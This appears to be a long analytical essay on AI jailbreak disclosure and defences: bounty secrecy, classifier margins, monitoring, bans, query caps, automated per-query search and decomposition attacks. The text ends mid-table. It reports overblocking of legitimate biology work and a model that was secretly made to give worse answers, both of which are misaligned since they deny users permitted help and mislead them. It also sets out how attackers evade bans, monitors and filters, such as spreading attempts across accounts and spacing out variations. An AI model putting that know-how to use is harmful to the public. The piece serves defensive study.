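SpaceXAI directs reports to an email address. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper sent a universal jailbreak to that address, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on making a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. This is one researcher's experience, but developers say they worry most about this kind of jailbreak.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, has outside experts grade developers' safety practices. In its Summer 2026 index, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each got a C+ for risk assessment, Meta a D+ and SpaceXAI a D−. The institute examined bounties and disclosure as part of the index, but the grade covers risk assessment as a whole. That may be why Google DeepMind scored as well as OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies that run jailbreak bounties.

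Researchers who get into a bounty must accept the developer's judgement. The developer writes the questions, grades the answers against a rubric that participants can't see, and decides when to make repairs. Gleave's organisation, FAR.AI, tests models for several developers before release and has personal contacts at others. Even so, he and Barton-Cooper say that developers dispute the severity of its findings, set repair dates on their own and don't guarantee to act on them.

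Developers have a motive to grade severity low, because a universal jailbreak undermines their claims about how much testing their safeguards have withstood. Whether a jailbreak is labelled universal can also matter outside the bounty. When the US government acted over a Fable 5 jailbreak in June 2026, Anthropic called it "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak" (Willison, 2026). That description may have been accurate, but the company had a strong interest in describing it that way.

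Barton-Cooper and Gleave add that developers may prefer not to acknowledge reports, because a written record that they knew of a danger could help someone sue them for negligence. They offer no direct evidence that any developer has stayed silent for this reason. Both also find jailbreaks for a living or report them, so they would benefit from better reporting channels, though most of their complaints concern published rules that anyone can check.

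### Why developers want secrecy

To avoid encouraging attempts, Anthropic withholds the details of the biological threats it has prioritised. It also redacts company secrets, unfinished analyses and information that could help attackers from its safeguards report. Its test questions are sensitive because a list of them would show an attacker which steps the company considers important.

Anthropic's bounty agreement forbids participants to disclose jailbreaks without its consent, even ones it has already fixed. OpenAI's requires them to keep all prompts, answers, findings and communications confidential. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that researchers should keep full prompts and harmful answers confidential, but want them to be free to describe their work in general terms once the developer has fixed the flaw or a set period has passed.

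They also want researchers to be free to tell governments and other affected developers. Under current agreements, someone who finds a jailbreak that works on several companies' models may be forbidden to warn the others. This is a serious flaw in programmes meant to find reusable attacks, because the most reusable jailbreaks are the ones that the largest number of developers need to hear about. The Frontier Model Forum has arranged for its members to share such information, but outsiders can't tell how often they do.

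Anthropic's cyber programme shows that a developer can operate with less secrecy. Researchers can submit a jailbreak of Fable 5 without signing a non-disclosure agreement and can report it to other companies. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that Anthropic opened this channel because of government pressure, not because cyber jailbreaks are more dangerous than biological ones. There is also a safety reason to treat the two differently, since defenders can patch a software flaw once it is revealed, while information about how to make a pathogen stays dangerous. That is a reason to keep the harmful answers secret, but a much weaker reason to hide how many universal jailbreaks a company has confirmed or how long it took to block them.

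Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearinghouse that would receive reports, grade them by a common standard, alert every affected developer and publish statistics on repairs. They base the proposal on CERT/CC, which has coordinated reports of software flaws since 1988. In July 2026 researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI systems to CERT/CC, but the tool works only if developers choose to respond.

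Anthropic's policy provides for a different kind of outside check, in which external reviewers can read its Risk Reports with almost nothing redacted. They publish their views on the company's reasoning and on whether its public redactions are justified. Anthropic selects the reviewers, and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which also helps choose the company's board, must approve them. The reviewers judge the company's overall account of its risks, so they don't settle disputes over whether a particular jailbreak was universal.

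## Why some one-off bypasses are tolerated, and what is meant to catch them

Developers tolerate some one-off bypasses because nobody knows how to block them all. After launching Fable 5, Anthropic said that narrow jailbreaks could get past every safeguard in the industry. Developers can make their filters stricter, but this also blocks more harmless requests.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a model receives ten million requests a day, of which 100 are dangerous. At one setting, a filter catches 95 of the dangerous requests and wrongly blocks 0.1% of the others, or about 10,000. At a stricter setting, it catches 99 and wrongly blocks 1%, or about 100,000. The stricter setting stops four more dangerous requests and blocks about 90,000 more harmless ones. Few developers would choose it if those four requests were for help with petty fraud, but many would if they were for the hardest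 steps in making a biological weapon. GovAI's *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse* argues similarly that even fairly blunt restrictions on a model can be worth their side effects if the possible harm is severe, but that developers should otherwise prefer more targeted measures.

### The safety margin around Fable 5

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) illustrates the company's choice with a diagram of cybersecurity requests arranged from benign to harmful. Anthropic sets the classifier to start blocking well before requests become harmful, so it also blocks some that are probably fine. Anthropic calls this band of requests the safety margin, and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

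The margin should make small bypasses unimportant. If a jailbreak gets a request only slightly past the classifier, the attacker reaches something in the margin, such as help finding a flaw that other tools can also find. Anthropic calls this a minor jailbreak. It worries more about narrow jailbreaks, which unlock one harmful task, and most about universal ones. It still considers narrow jailbreaks typically low to moderate in severity, because the attacker can do little else with them.

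The diagram makes the margin look more protective than it is, because a classifier can judge only how harmful a request looks. The margin helps when a dangerous request looks a little safer than it is, but even a wider margin may not help if an attacker disguises the request well enough to look like routine debugging.

Anthropic later listed what its cyber classifiers should block:

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
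|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits | Block until Anthropic can better verify who is asking |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
| Benign | Debugging, fixing known flaws, analysing logs | Allow, apart from some mistaken blocks |

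Penetration testers break into systems with the owner's permission, so Anthropic is deliberately blocking legitimate professional work here. A false-positive rate that counts only the classifier's mistakes would leave these users out.

### Legitimate work that the filters blocked

Anthropic was even stricter in biology. Its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says the company launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked, because refining the classifier first would have delayed the release by weeks or months. At launch, Anthropic's head of product management, Dianne Na Penn, acknowledged to Fortune (2026) that the safeguards would block some benign requests. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* found that even "What is protein?" set off the filters.

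In August, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's list of permitted and forbidden topics with help from outside experts, then retrained the classifier. The update mostly helped patients, students and clinicians. Fable 5 still passed questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design to a weaker model, and Anthropic acknowledged that professional biologists and drug developers could not yet use Fable 5 for their research.

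Some blocks may have endangered public health. According to Digital Trends, which summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation, Claude's restrictions interfered with the work of researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) during a hantavirus outbreak. The researchers needed information about a pathogen, which someone planning an attack might also ask for.

Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify software flaws that its safeguards should have kept it from finding. Anthropic considered the bypass minor, but trained a new classifier that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time. The classifier also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding. If Anthropic responded to every minor jailbreak this way, the model would become steadily less useful to programmers.

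### Catching an attacker who needs many requests

A safeguard that often misses a single dangerous request may still catch someone who has to make many. Ryan Greenblatt and Buck Shlegeris make this argument in *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AIs*, a 2024 post that treats biological weapons and cybercrime separately. For biological weapons, they assume that a small team without top experts would need hundreds or thousands of answers from the AI.

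In their example, several monitoring models score every request to a special biology service, and people review the most suspicious 0.1%. Suppose that a competent attacker needs 100 answers and that each request has only a 5% chance of being among those the monitors flag. Then:

chance of catching the attacker = 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99.4%

The monitors miss 95% of the dangerous requests but catch nearly every attacker, because one detection is enough to ban the user and call the police. But if 200 such attackers tried, about one would be expected to finish. Greenblatt and Shlegeris therefore suggest that if the FBI has more than three open investigations into attempts to build weapons with the model, the developer should shut down the biology service or make its monitoring much more reliable.

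The share of attackers caught depends heavily on how many answers they need. With the same 5% chance per request, the monitors would catch 79% of attackers who needed 30 answers, 40% of those who needed ten, and 5% of those who needed one. Greenblatt and Shlegeris think it unlikely that between one and 30 very good answers would be enough, but say this could be a crux.

The monitors' mistakes also have to be fairly independent. A jailbreak that works on the monitors as well as the model could hide all 100 requests. Greenblatt and Shlegeris hope to prevent this by using several different monitors and banning people before they get much practice. They propose testing the system with red teams of biologists and language-model experts, who should be very likely to be caught if they make about 50 varied requests. Most bounties mainly test whether a jailbreak gets answers, not whether monitors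 would catch the attacker.

The speed of review also matters, because an attacker could send 100 requests in an afternoon. A reviewer who reads the flagged request a week later would be too late to withhold the answers, but the police might still be in time, since laboratory work takes much longer than asking questions. None of this works for a model with public weights, because people can run it without the developer seeing their requests.

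For cybercrime, Greenblatt and Shlegeris tolerate many more bypasses. They reason that thousands of people already hack for a living, so a model mainly makes their labour cheaper. A developer might therefore be able to let through as many as 100,000 criminal requests while keeping damage below $100 million. They assumed that models would not be massively better than people at hacking. Anthropic now says that Mythos 5 can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts, so one successful request could do far more damage than they estimated in 2024.

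A commenter on the post raised the same problem for biology, where a model better than any expert might do great harm with a handful of answers. The reply was that this was a valid concern, but one that might not arise until AI had already transformed the world. A possible exception was specialised software for designing drugs or viruses, where a person could perhaps check every request.

### Stored conversations, bans and identity checks

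Monitoring after the fact requires records. Anthropic required Fable 5 customers to let it keep their data for 30 days so it could study and stop jailbreaks, and it says this policy has real drawbacks in its dealings with customers. Thirty days is enough to reconstruct an attack that takes a few weeks. But in a 2025 analysis, Anthropic expected some attackers to need answers over several months. Their early conversations could be gone by the time a later one looked suspicious, unless something had already led the company to keep them.

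Records are also useful only if someone searches them, which Anthropic had made a lower priority a few months before launching Fable 5.

Bans need careful review because even good monitors will flag many innocent people. At Greenblatt and Shlegeris's false-positive rate of 0.1%, a biologist who sends 100 harmless requests has about a 10% chance of being flagged at least once. Another commenter, imagining the position of a biology student, said a temporary ban would make them switch to a competitor with looser safeguards, and that they might pay more for it. Developers therefore have a commercial reason to ban fewer people.

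Identity checks make bans harder to evade and can exempt known researchers from some blocks. Anthropic's verification programme for life scientists gives approved users less restrictive safeguards for biology. According to The Irish Times, OpenAI and Google DeepMind also vet users before giving them access to advanced capabilities, and all three companies monitor account activity.

### Repairing the filters after an attack

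Monitoring also gives developers examples of new attacks, which they can use to retrain their classifiers. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) tested how much a developer could learn from very few examples. It used six known jailbreak strategies, including Crescendo, Skeleton Key and many-shot jailbreaking, against three models that each had a separate input filter.

Peng and colleagues gave each defence as few as one successful example of each jailbreak strategy. In a step they call proliferation, a language model then imitated the example for other harmful requests, making up to 1,000 attempts per strategy. The researchers compared five ways of using the results, such as writing text-matching rules or retraining the filter.

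Retraining worked best. It reduced the success rate of further attacks using the same strategies by a factor of more than 240. For altered versions of those strategies, such as Morse code in place of a simple substitution cipher, the reduction was more than 15-fold. Without proliferation, the retrained filter let through about 12% of attacks across both tests, compared with about 1.3% with the full set of imitations.

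Retraining barely increased refusals of harmless requests, but the researchers had trained the filter on harmless requests from the same collection, which probably made this result look better. They also chose the altered attacks in advance, so nobody was probing the retrained filter for a way around it. The experiment assumed, too, that the developer would recognise a successful jailbreak soon after it happened.

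Peng and colleagues listed conditions for relying on rapid repair. The developer has to notice new jailbreaks and update the system before attackers do much harm. A single failure also has to be fairly harmless, which is more likely if the attacker needs to use a jailbroken model for a long time. Rapid repair is therefore a poor defence against someone who needs only one dangerous answer.

Later researchers have tried to automate more of the process. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) describes a filter that looks for prompts unlike its training data and learns from them while retaining most of its earlier training. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) follows a small filter through six rounds of updates based on live traffic. The system looked for both new jailbreak techniques and kinds of harmful content the filter had never covered.

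*GuardrailAgent* (2026) proposes automatic updates, for instance weekly or monthly, from public collections of jailbreaks and newly published research. This should help against popular attacks, but not against one that a small group has kept private. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (2026) monitors the model's internal activity for signs that the mix of attacks has changed. This doesn't require knowing whether any attack worked, but a few hundred requests among millions might still be too few to detect.

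Repairs made after a breach seem to help but leave gaps. *What Victims Take Away* (2026) studied players who attacked one another's systems with prompt injections and could change their own defences. After a breach, attacks from the same family as the successful attack worked 52% of the time until the player first changed their defence, and 22% of the time afterwards, close to their 26% success rate against other players. Half of the changes came within about three hours. The before and after figures cover partly different breaches, so the changes in defence may not explain the whole drop.

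### Dangerous answers in ordinary use

On 25 July 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that hundreds of people had asked ChatGPT about poisons and biological weapons after OpenAI upgraded the model the previous summer. According to CybersecAsia's *Investigative report reveals upgraded AI chatbot provided biological weapons instructions* (2026), the topics included ricin, spreading pathogens through the air and a vaccine-resistant measles virus. Biology and counterterrorism experts later judged some of the answers "deadly accurate".

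The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* reports that, according to OpenAI employees, even high-school biology students could have followed some of the guides. Executives had reportedly told staff that the models should not refuse too often, because this would block health researchers. OpenAI worried about the same false positives that Anthropic accepted a year later with Fable 5.

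The reports don't establish how many of these users were dangerous. Pearl (2026), in *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons*, notes that the Journal strongly implied the use was real rather than authorised testing, and that most of the questions concerned poisons. The users may still have been curious or testing the model's limits. He also suggests that, for now, reliable books are probably more dangerous than AI models.

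These cases are poor examples of a tolerable one-off bypass. In press accounts, ChatGPT answered users' questions, and there is little sign that the users needed elaborate jailbreaks. If they could simply ask, the safeguards had a gap that anyone could use, which is worse than a trick that works once. A step-by-step guide also goes well beyond an isolated fact.

Most of the questions may have fallen outside the catastrophic harms that developers prioritise, because a poisoner usually threatens a few people, not thousands. That would explain why safeguards against biological weapons were less focused on them. According to Realitatea's *ChatGPT, în centrul unui scandal uriaș*, one user got detailed information about making ricin and then reportedly mentioned wanting to kill their parents. Someone with that aim may need only one recipe, so a system designed to catch people over hundreds of requests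 offers potential victims very little protection.

OpenAI found and banned the accounts, so part of its monitoring worked. But the users already had their answers, and OpenAI did not tell the authorities. US law did not require it to, although Glavcom's *ChatGPT видавав інструкції зі створення біозброї сотням користувачів* notes that OpenAI had said it might refer threats against other people to the police. Greenblatt and Shlegeris's plan depends on such referrals to stop the attacker and to show the developer when its safeguards need tightening. A bill introduced in Congress in June 2026 would require developers of the most advanced models to report dangerous capabilities and safety incidents within seven days.

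The Journal also reported that Cisco's researchers got potentially dangerous answers from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns by gradually steering the discussion. The Next Web's account of these biology tests gives a success rate of up to 88%. That probably isn't the rate for biological weapons questions on those three chatbots, because it matches the highest rate in Cisco's broader tests, which was for Grok 4.1 Fast.

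Cisco's technique is somewhere between a one-off bypass and a universal jailbreak, because an attacker can reuse the approach but has to steer each conversation afresh. The press accounts don't say how many different questions it got the models to answer, or whether an ordinary customer who kept trying would have lost their account. The tests therefore show that the models can give dangerous answers, but not that an attacker could get enough of them to complete a long project.

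Developers have disputed other alarming examples. In April 2026 the New York Times published an account, reprinted as The Star's *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026), in which a chatbot told David Relman how to plan a massacre. An AI company had hired him to test the model before its public release, so it still had a chance to fix the failure. According to GNET, developers said that many of the tests in such reports used older models, that newer ones would refuse some of the most serious prompts, and that the answers did not meaningfully increase an untrained person's ability to cause harm.

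### What attackers learn from tolerated bypasses

Tolerating bypasses lets attackers practise. They learn from each answer which wording works, and each block helps them find the limits. Fable 5 makes this easier because it notifies users when it blocks a request. For requests for help with training frontier AI models, Anthropic initially had the model give worse answers without telling the user. It abandoned this after a backlash from researchers, who could no longer tell whether a poor answer was the best the model could do. Hidden blocks would give attackers less information, but they would also make the model less trustworthy for everyone else.

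Attackers can also pass on what they learn. *What Victims Take Away* found that some players copied attacks made on them and used them against others. Bans don't prevent this or stop people from practising on a model with public weights.

Repairs also can't recall an answer that someone has already saved, which matters most when the answer contains an exceptionally dangerous piece of information.

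Kevin Esvelt, a biologist who has advised Anthropic and OpenAI, would tolerate fewer such leaks. He argues in Ynetnews' *AI chatbots showed scientists how to make biological weapons, NYT reports* that AI companies should restrict a broader range of biological information to approved users. This would protect against people who need only one answer, if the companies approve the right users and the filters work. But Fable 5 launched with restrictions close to this for the general public, and they blocked a question about what protein is.

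## Automated search for a new jailbreak for each request

Developers can tolerate one-off bypasses only if attackers have to work for each one. In per-query jailbreaking, attackers use a program to search for a new bypass for each request. If the program can find one every time, someone who needs fifty answers can run it fifty times without a reusable prompt, and blocking reusable prompts would protect very little.

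The usual reply is that the definition by Sharma and colleagues already covers automated approaches. Clymer and colleagues are more explicit in their example safety case, defining a universal jailbreak as a function, either automatic or easy for a person to carry out, that turns a question into a prompt that gets an answer as good as an unrestricted model's. Under either definition, a program that reliably finds a bypass for each request is itself a universal jailbreak.

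Under the wider definition, a program that finds a new jailbreak for each request counts as a universal jailbreak. A developer that sets out to stop universal jailbreaks has to stop such programs too, so the aim already covers the danger the objection describes. The wider definition also fits what attackers want, because they care about getting a usable answer, not about whether the jailbreak text is the same each time.

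But the reply makes the aim much less practical. A developer can collect a reusable prompt and retrain its classifiers on variations of it, which blocks the prompt for everyone. A search program stays on the attacker's computer, so the developer sees only different prompts, each of which the attacker discards after it works. OpenAI's bounties and FAR.AI's tests also largely exclude such programs, so finding no universal jailbreak in either is weak evidence that a system resists automated search.

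If one-off bypasses are so common that a program can find one for every request, tolerating them amounts to tolerating a universal jailbreak. The developer therefore has to make bypasses rare enough, or the search for them easy enough to notice, that nobody can collect fifty.

### Retries and bans in a long task

The pⁿ model gave the attacker one try at each step. If the attacker gets up to k tries at each of n steps, and each try works with probability p, then:

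chance of finishing = (1 − (1 − p)ᵏ)ⁿ

With a bypass rate of p = 0.3 and one try per step, an attacker has almost no chance of completing a fifty-step task. The chance is 0.01% with five tries per step, about 24% with ten, and 96% with twenty. A fairly low bypass rate therefore gives little protection unless something limits the retries. At p = 0.1, an attacker with ten tries per step would almost always fail to complete the task, but one with fifty would succeed 77% of the time.

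A developer can also let people retry but ban some of them. Suppose that each attempt carries a chance b of a ban that arrives before the answer does. The attacker completes a step only if a bypass comes before a ban:

chance of finishing = (p(1 − b) / (p + b − pb))ⁿ

With p = 0.3 and a 1% chance of a ban, the attacker finishes fifty steps about 19% of the time.

| Chance that an attempt works | 0.1% chance of a ban | 1% chance of a ban | 5% chance of a ban |
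|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 37% | 0.01% | Practically zero |
| 30% | 85% | 19% | 0.03% |
| 90% | 95% | 57% | 6% |

The 5% row is close to the share of recorded attacks that got past the chemical-weapons classifiers in Sharma and colleagues' automated test. The 90% row could describe a good reusable prompt. When bans are very rare, the reusable prompt is only slightly better than searching afresh with a 30% success rate. When each attempt carries a 5% chance of a ban, the reusable prompt is nearly 200 times better, because the attacker makes far fewer attempts. Blocking reusable prompts first therefore helps a developer with good enforcement much more than one that seldom bans anyone.

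When b is much smaller than p, the formula is close to e^(−nb/p), so halving the bypass rate helps the developer about as much as doubling the chance of a ban. If only blocked attempts can lead to a ban, which is probably more realistic, the 19% rises to 32%. Someone who needs only one answer gets it 97% of the time at p = 0.3 and b = 1%, so bans hardly affect them.

### New accounts

A ban ends the attack only if the attacker can't come back. The attacker keeps the answers already collected, so they can continue from the same step with a new account. At p = 0.3 and b = 1%, one spare account raises the chance of finishing from 19% to 50%, two raise it to 76%, and four to 97%. An attacker with unlimited accounts would be banned fewer than two times on average.

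Clymer and colleagues suggest measuring a ban by how much time an attacker loses to it. In their plan, the main red team keeps its accounts, since constant bans would interrupt the search for jailbreaks, but is given a time penalty whenever a real user would have been banned. A separate team measures how long it takes to get round the identity checks, and experts adjust the estimate for illegal methods that the team can't try. The average attacker in the example loses about twelve days if a new account takes a week to get, but the bans achieve almost nothing if it takes five minutes.

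Checks that only try to tell people from software may not add much protection. *Broken Gates* (2026), a study of websites' defences against bots, found that once an AI agent had a way past the defences, each further attempt had no measurable extra cost. Identity checks should cost the attacker more, because each new account needs another identity.

Developers can also link accounts, for example through payment details, devices or similar requests, and count attempts across the whole group. Otherwise, an attacker could stay under a per-account limit by using many accounts. The fifty-step task needs 167 attempts on average, which is only eight or nine per account if they are spread over twenty accounts. *Bicycle Attacks Considered Harmful* (2020) describes a similar tactic in password guessing, where an attacker with many usernames can avoid lockouts by alternating between accounts. An attacker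 who wants one particular account can guess slowly instead.

Linking accounts can harm honest users who share a network or an employer with an attacker. Malicious people can also abuse lockouts by deliberately entering wrong passwords for someone else's account. Getting someone's AI account locked is harder, because the attacker would first have to get into it. But one customer of a company that builds on the model could get the whole company suspended if the developer couldn't tell the company's customers apart.

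### Requests that resist many attempts

So far every step has had the same p, which is unrealistic. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024) found that the average success rate over many harmful requests rose with the number of attempts k in a fairly regular way:

−log(average success rate) ≈ a × k^(−c)

Here a and c are constants for each model, and the left-hand side shrinks towards zero as the success rate approaches 100%. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) found this puzzling in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*. If each attempt at a single request succeeds with fixed probability p, the chance that all k attempts fail is (1 − p)ᵏ, which falls exponentially as k grows. The average success rate across requests should then improve much faster than the power law.

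Schaeffer and colleagues attribute the difference between the exponential pattern for each request and the power law for the average to variation in p across requests. The chance that a given request still fails falls exponentially with the number of attempts, but a few requests have such a small p that they need a very large number of attempts, which slows the average decline. They prove that a power law appears when the distribution of p has a particular shape near zero, and they found roughly that shape in data from 159 harmful prompts. If the exponent c were 0.3 (an invented value), ten times as many attempts would roughly halve the share of requests that still failed. Llama 3 8B did not follow the power law, because every prompt eventually worked on it and none remained to slow the average.

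*Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes that the data follow a clean power law. This is a reason to distrust forecasts that use a few hundred attempts to predict what 100,000 would achieve, but requests could still differ greatly in difficulty.

One hard step can greatly reduce the chance of completing a long task. Suppose each try has a 30% chance of success on 49 steps and a 1% chance on the last. An attacker with ten tries per step would complete the task about 2% of the time, compared with 24% if all 50 steps had the 30% rate. With unlimited tries but a 1% chance of a ban on each, the hard step lowers the completion rate from 19% to about 10%. An average success rate across steps can therefore make an attacker look much closer to finishing a project than they are.

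If a request is hard to jailbreak, the attacker may be able to find the information elsewhere or change the plan. The difficulty therefore protects people only if the attacker needs the model to answer that request. Developers' heavier safeguards on the most dangerous topics would help, since requests on those topics should then have the lowest p.

### How far automation has come

Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2026) report in *Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents* that, for 97% of 70 requests, ordinary reasoning models acting as attackers got a maximally harmful answer from at least one of nine target models. This figure is a poor estimate of p because a request counted if any pairing of attacker and target succeeded. Claude 4 Sonnet gave such an answer to only two of the 70 requests, while DeepSeek-V3 did so for 90%. For someone who wants help that only the best-defended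 model can give, the relevant rate is that model's, not the pooled rate.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes attacks that broke 12 published defences, most of them more than 90% of the time, although most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. The paper assumes an attacker with a great deal of computing power and deliberately does not study how hard each defence was to break. By its standard, taken from cryptography, a defence that a cluster of GPUs can break in a day offers no real security.

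That is the right standard for a claim that a defence can't be broken. Developers who prioritise universal jailbreaks claim only that most would-be attackers will give up before they break the defence, so the cost of an attack matters. Clymer and colleagues' novice has less than $30,000, so a defence that took $100,000 to beat would fail Nasr and colleagues' test but still stop the novice. Few developers should take much comfort from this, since a day on a cluster may well cost less than $30,000. In 2025, human red-teamers also still had an edge over automated attacks, and they succeeded in every scenario they tried.

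The best evidence on deployed systems comes from UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* (2026), in which an automated attack got past Anthropic's classifiers for about $330 and OpenAI's input classifier for GPT-5 for about $210. UK AISI believes it was the first automated attack to defeat Anthropic's classifiers. The dollar figures exclude the months of research behind the attack and the skill needed to repeat it. Even with UK AISI's help, a researcher at a leading company took several weeks to reproduce it.

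The program found a reusable prefix, which is a universal jailbreak in the ordinary sense. This gives some support to the developers' priority. The search against Anthropic's classifiers took about 660,000 queries. Repeating a search of that size for each of fifty requests would take 33 million queries and about $16,500, so an attacker would do far better to search once and reuse the result. Fresh searches are attractive mainly when the defence is weak and each search is short, so attackers have more reason to look for something reusable as defences improve.

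Better search programs could change this. *Diagnose Before You Refine* (2026) reports an automated attack whose advantage over earlier ones is largest when only a few attempts are allowed. The attack did less well against more resistant models such as Claude Haiku 5.5.

### Knowing which answer to keep

A program that retries also has to know when to stop. It can easily recognise a refusal, but a wrong answer may look just like a right one. Suppose that 30% of attempts bring a correct answer, 20% bring a convincing wrong one and the rest bring refusals. A novice who accepts the first full answer will be right 60% of the time, however many refusals came before it. On a stubborn request where only 1% of attempts bring a correct answer and 20% still bring a wrong one, the novice will be right about 5% of the time. (These figures are invented.)

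Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, studied the same problem in programming, using tests that let some faulty code through. More attempts could not reduce the chance that a given attempt would produce faulty code that passed the tests. Once they counted the harm of accepting faulty code, the best number of attempts was often below ten.

An attacker could ask other AI models to check the answers, but *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) found that adding more judges can make them more likely to accept a wrong answer if they share blind spots. A stronger model gives the attacker more correct answers, but the paper also found that stronger models' mistakes get past fixed checks more often.

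Researchers who measure jailbreaks have the same difficulty. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) leaves open whether the extra successes from repeated attempts are real or are partly incoherent answers that the grader wrongly counted. Clymer and colleagues describe a more realistic test, in which red-teamers lose time for each wrong answer they submit, as a novice would in the laboratory. In their main example, however, they let red-teamers resubmit freely, which is cautious because it overstates what a novice could do.

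Per-query jailbreaking is therefore most useful to people who can tell good answers from bad ones, such as trained biologists and many cyberattackers. It is much less useful to untrained people, who are the main concern in the argument for blocking universal jailbreaks.

### Making the search slow and visible

Developers can limit what attackers learn from each attempt. Nasr and colleagues distinguish attackers who can see inside a model, attackers who see its numerical scores, and attackers who see only its final output. A classifier that reports only "blocked" or "not blocked" keeps outsiders in the last group. According to UK AISI, this is enough to stop most earlier automated attacks, which relied on scores or other detailed feedback. It did not stop UK AISI's own attack, but that attack needed hundreds of thousands of queries. The lack of detail also means honest users can't tell which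 part of a harmless request caused the block.

Developers can also lower p. Hagendorff and colleagues added a fixed reminder to every message, telling the target model to refuse if the conversation had been escalating towards harm. In a test of this defence with DeepSeek-R1 as the attacker, only five of 900 messages drew a maximally harmful answer. The worst answer in each conversation averaged 2.6 on a five-point scale, compared with 4.0 in the main experiment. The test used only ten requests, and the researchers did not measure how often the reminder would make a model refuse harmless ones.

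The simplest limit is a cap on attempts. *SafeKeeper* (2017), which describes a system for protecting website passwords, gives the example of 144 attempts every 24 hours, to be used at any time. This allows as many guesses per day as enforcing a ten-minute wait after each one, but users who mistype their password can try again immediately.

A daily query cap works well alongside a strong classifier but is a poor substitute for one. At 144 queries a day, a single account would need about twelve and a half years to run the search that UK AISI ran against Anthropic's classifiers. But an attacker who succeeds 30% of the time needs only about 167 attempts for all fifty steps, and would finish on the second day.

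Many honest users send more than 144 requests a day, so a developer would do better to count only blocked requests. The attacker in the example has about 117 of these over the whole task, so a limit of ten a day would make it take about twelve days. A chemist who sends 100 requests a day and has 3.4% of them blocked, the rate Anthropic measured for chemistry conversations in 2025, would rarely reach the limit of ten. A limit of three a day would stop that chemist on about half of days.

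Companies that make DNA to order face a similar problem, because someone could submit many sequences to learn which ones the screening catches. *Analysis of the Security Design, Engineering, and Implementation of the SecureDNA System* (2025) describes a screening service that counts each customer's sequences over the previous 24 hours and compares the total with a limit written into the customer's login token. Its designers told the analysts that they rely mainly on auditing to catch such attacks. They can revoke a token, or the whole chain of certificates behind it.

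For AI models, the equivalent of auditing is to look for patterns across many requests. An honest user whose request is blocked by a filter may reword it two or three times, while a search program may send hundreds of close variations. If a developer bans any account after five blocked versions of the same request, an attacker with p = 0.3 gets five tries per step, and the chance of finishing fifty steps on one account falls to about one in ten thousand. The attacker can make the variations look less alike, leave days between them or move them to other accounts, so the developer also needs to link accounts.

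UK AISI recommends this kind of monitoring because its attack is hard to recognise in any single exchange. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs*, the paper behind UK AISI's announcement, reports that the search triggers relatively many flags. UK AISI ran the search on accounts that were exempt from bans, so the test did not show how far it would get on ordinary accounts. Anthropic and OpenAI have since added measures against this attack, but the announcement gives no figures for how well they work.

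## Combining many narrow requests

A patient attacker may not need a jailbreak. They can make requests that each look harmless and break no rule, then combine the answers elsewhere, which researchers call decomposition. This is a harder objection to prioritising universal jailbreaks than automated search is. Widening the definition of "universal jailbreak" doesn't address it, because a developer could block every jailbreak and still answer all of these requests.

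Suppose a customer asks the bookshop's chatbot, which must not reveal the murderer, about a novel's eight suspects one at a time. Once the chatbot has truthfully said that seven are innocent, the customer knows the eighth is the murderer, but a filter that looks for the murderer's name never finds it.

Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, gave one of the first formal accounts of this problem. They measure how much an attacker learns from a series of permitted answers:

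leakage = p(after) × log(p(after) / p(before))

Here p is the attacker's confidence in the correct answer, before and after asking. The customer's p starts at one in eight. With natural logarithms, the leakage is 0.17 once four suspects are cleared, 0.69 after six and 2.08 after seven. Two-thirds of the leakage comes from the last answer, which looks just like the others. A filter could refuse just the last question if it saw the whole series, but it can't identify that question when it sees each one alone.

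An attacker can send all the pieces of a harmful task to one model, or divide them between a strong, guarded model and a weak, unguarded one. The attacker can also collect many narrow jailbreaks, but then each piece breaks a rule and needs its own bypass.

### Splitting a task within one model

Glukhov and colleagues tested their idea on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology and chemistry that a safety filter had flagged. A small model wrote harmless-looking subquestions, sent them to a larger guarded model and used the replies to choose an answer. With one small model as the attacker, average leakage on the biology questions was 0.95, against 0.43 for the PAIR jailbreak. The filter also flagged the subquestions less often. The difference on chemistry was smaller and not statistically significant.

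They also proved that any defence that guarantees a limit on this leakage makes the model less useful to honest users. The bookshop's chatbot could stop people from eliminating suspects only by refusing some ordinary questions about them.

The test questions did not represent real misuse well. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, found that two Claude models answered more than 99.9% of questions from the same collection without refusing, so an attacker would have little reason to split them. They built a harder set of 50 biology questions that Claude refused and that weak models usually got wrong. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, split the questions and combined the answers.

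| Guarded model | Correct when asked directly | Correct with the best jailbreak tested | Correct with the improved splitting method |
|---|---|---|---|
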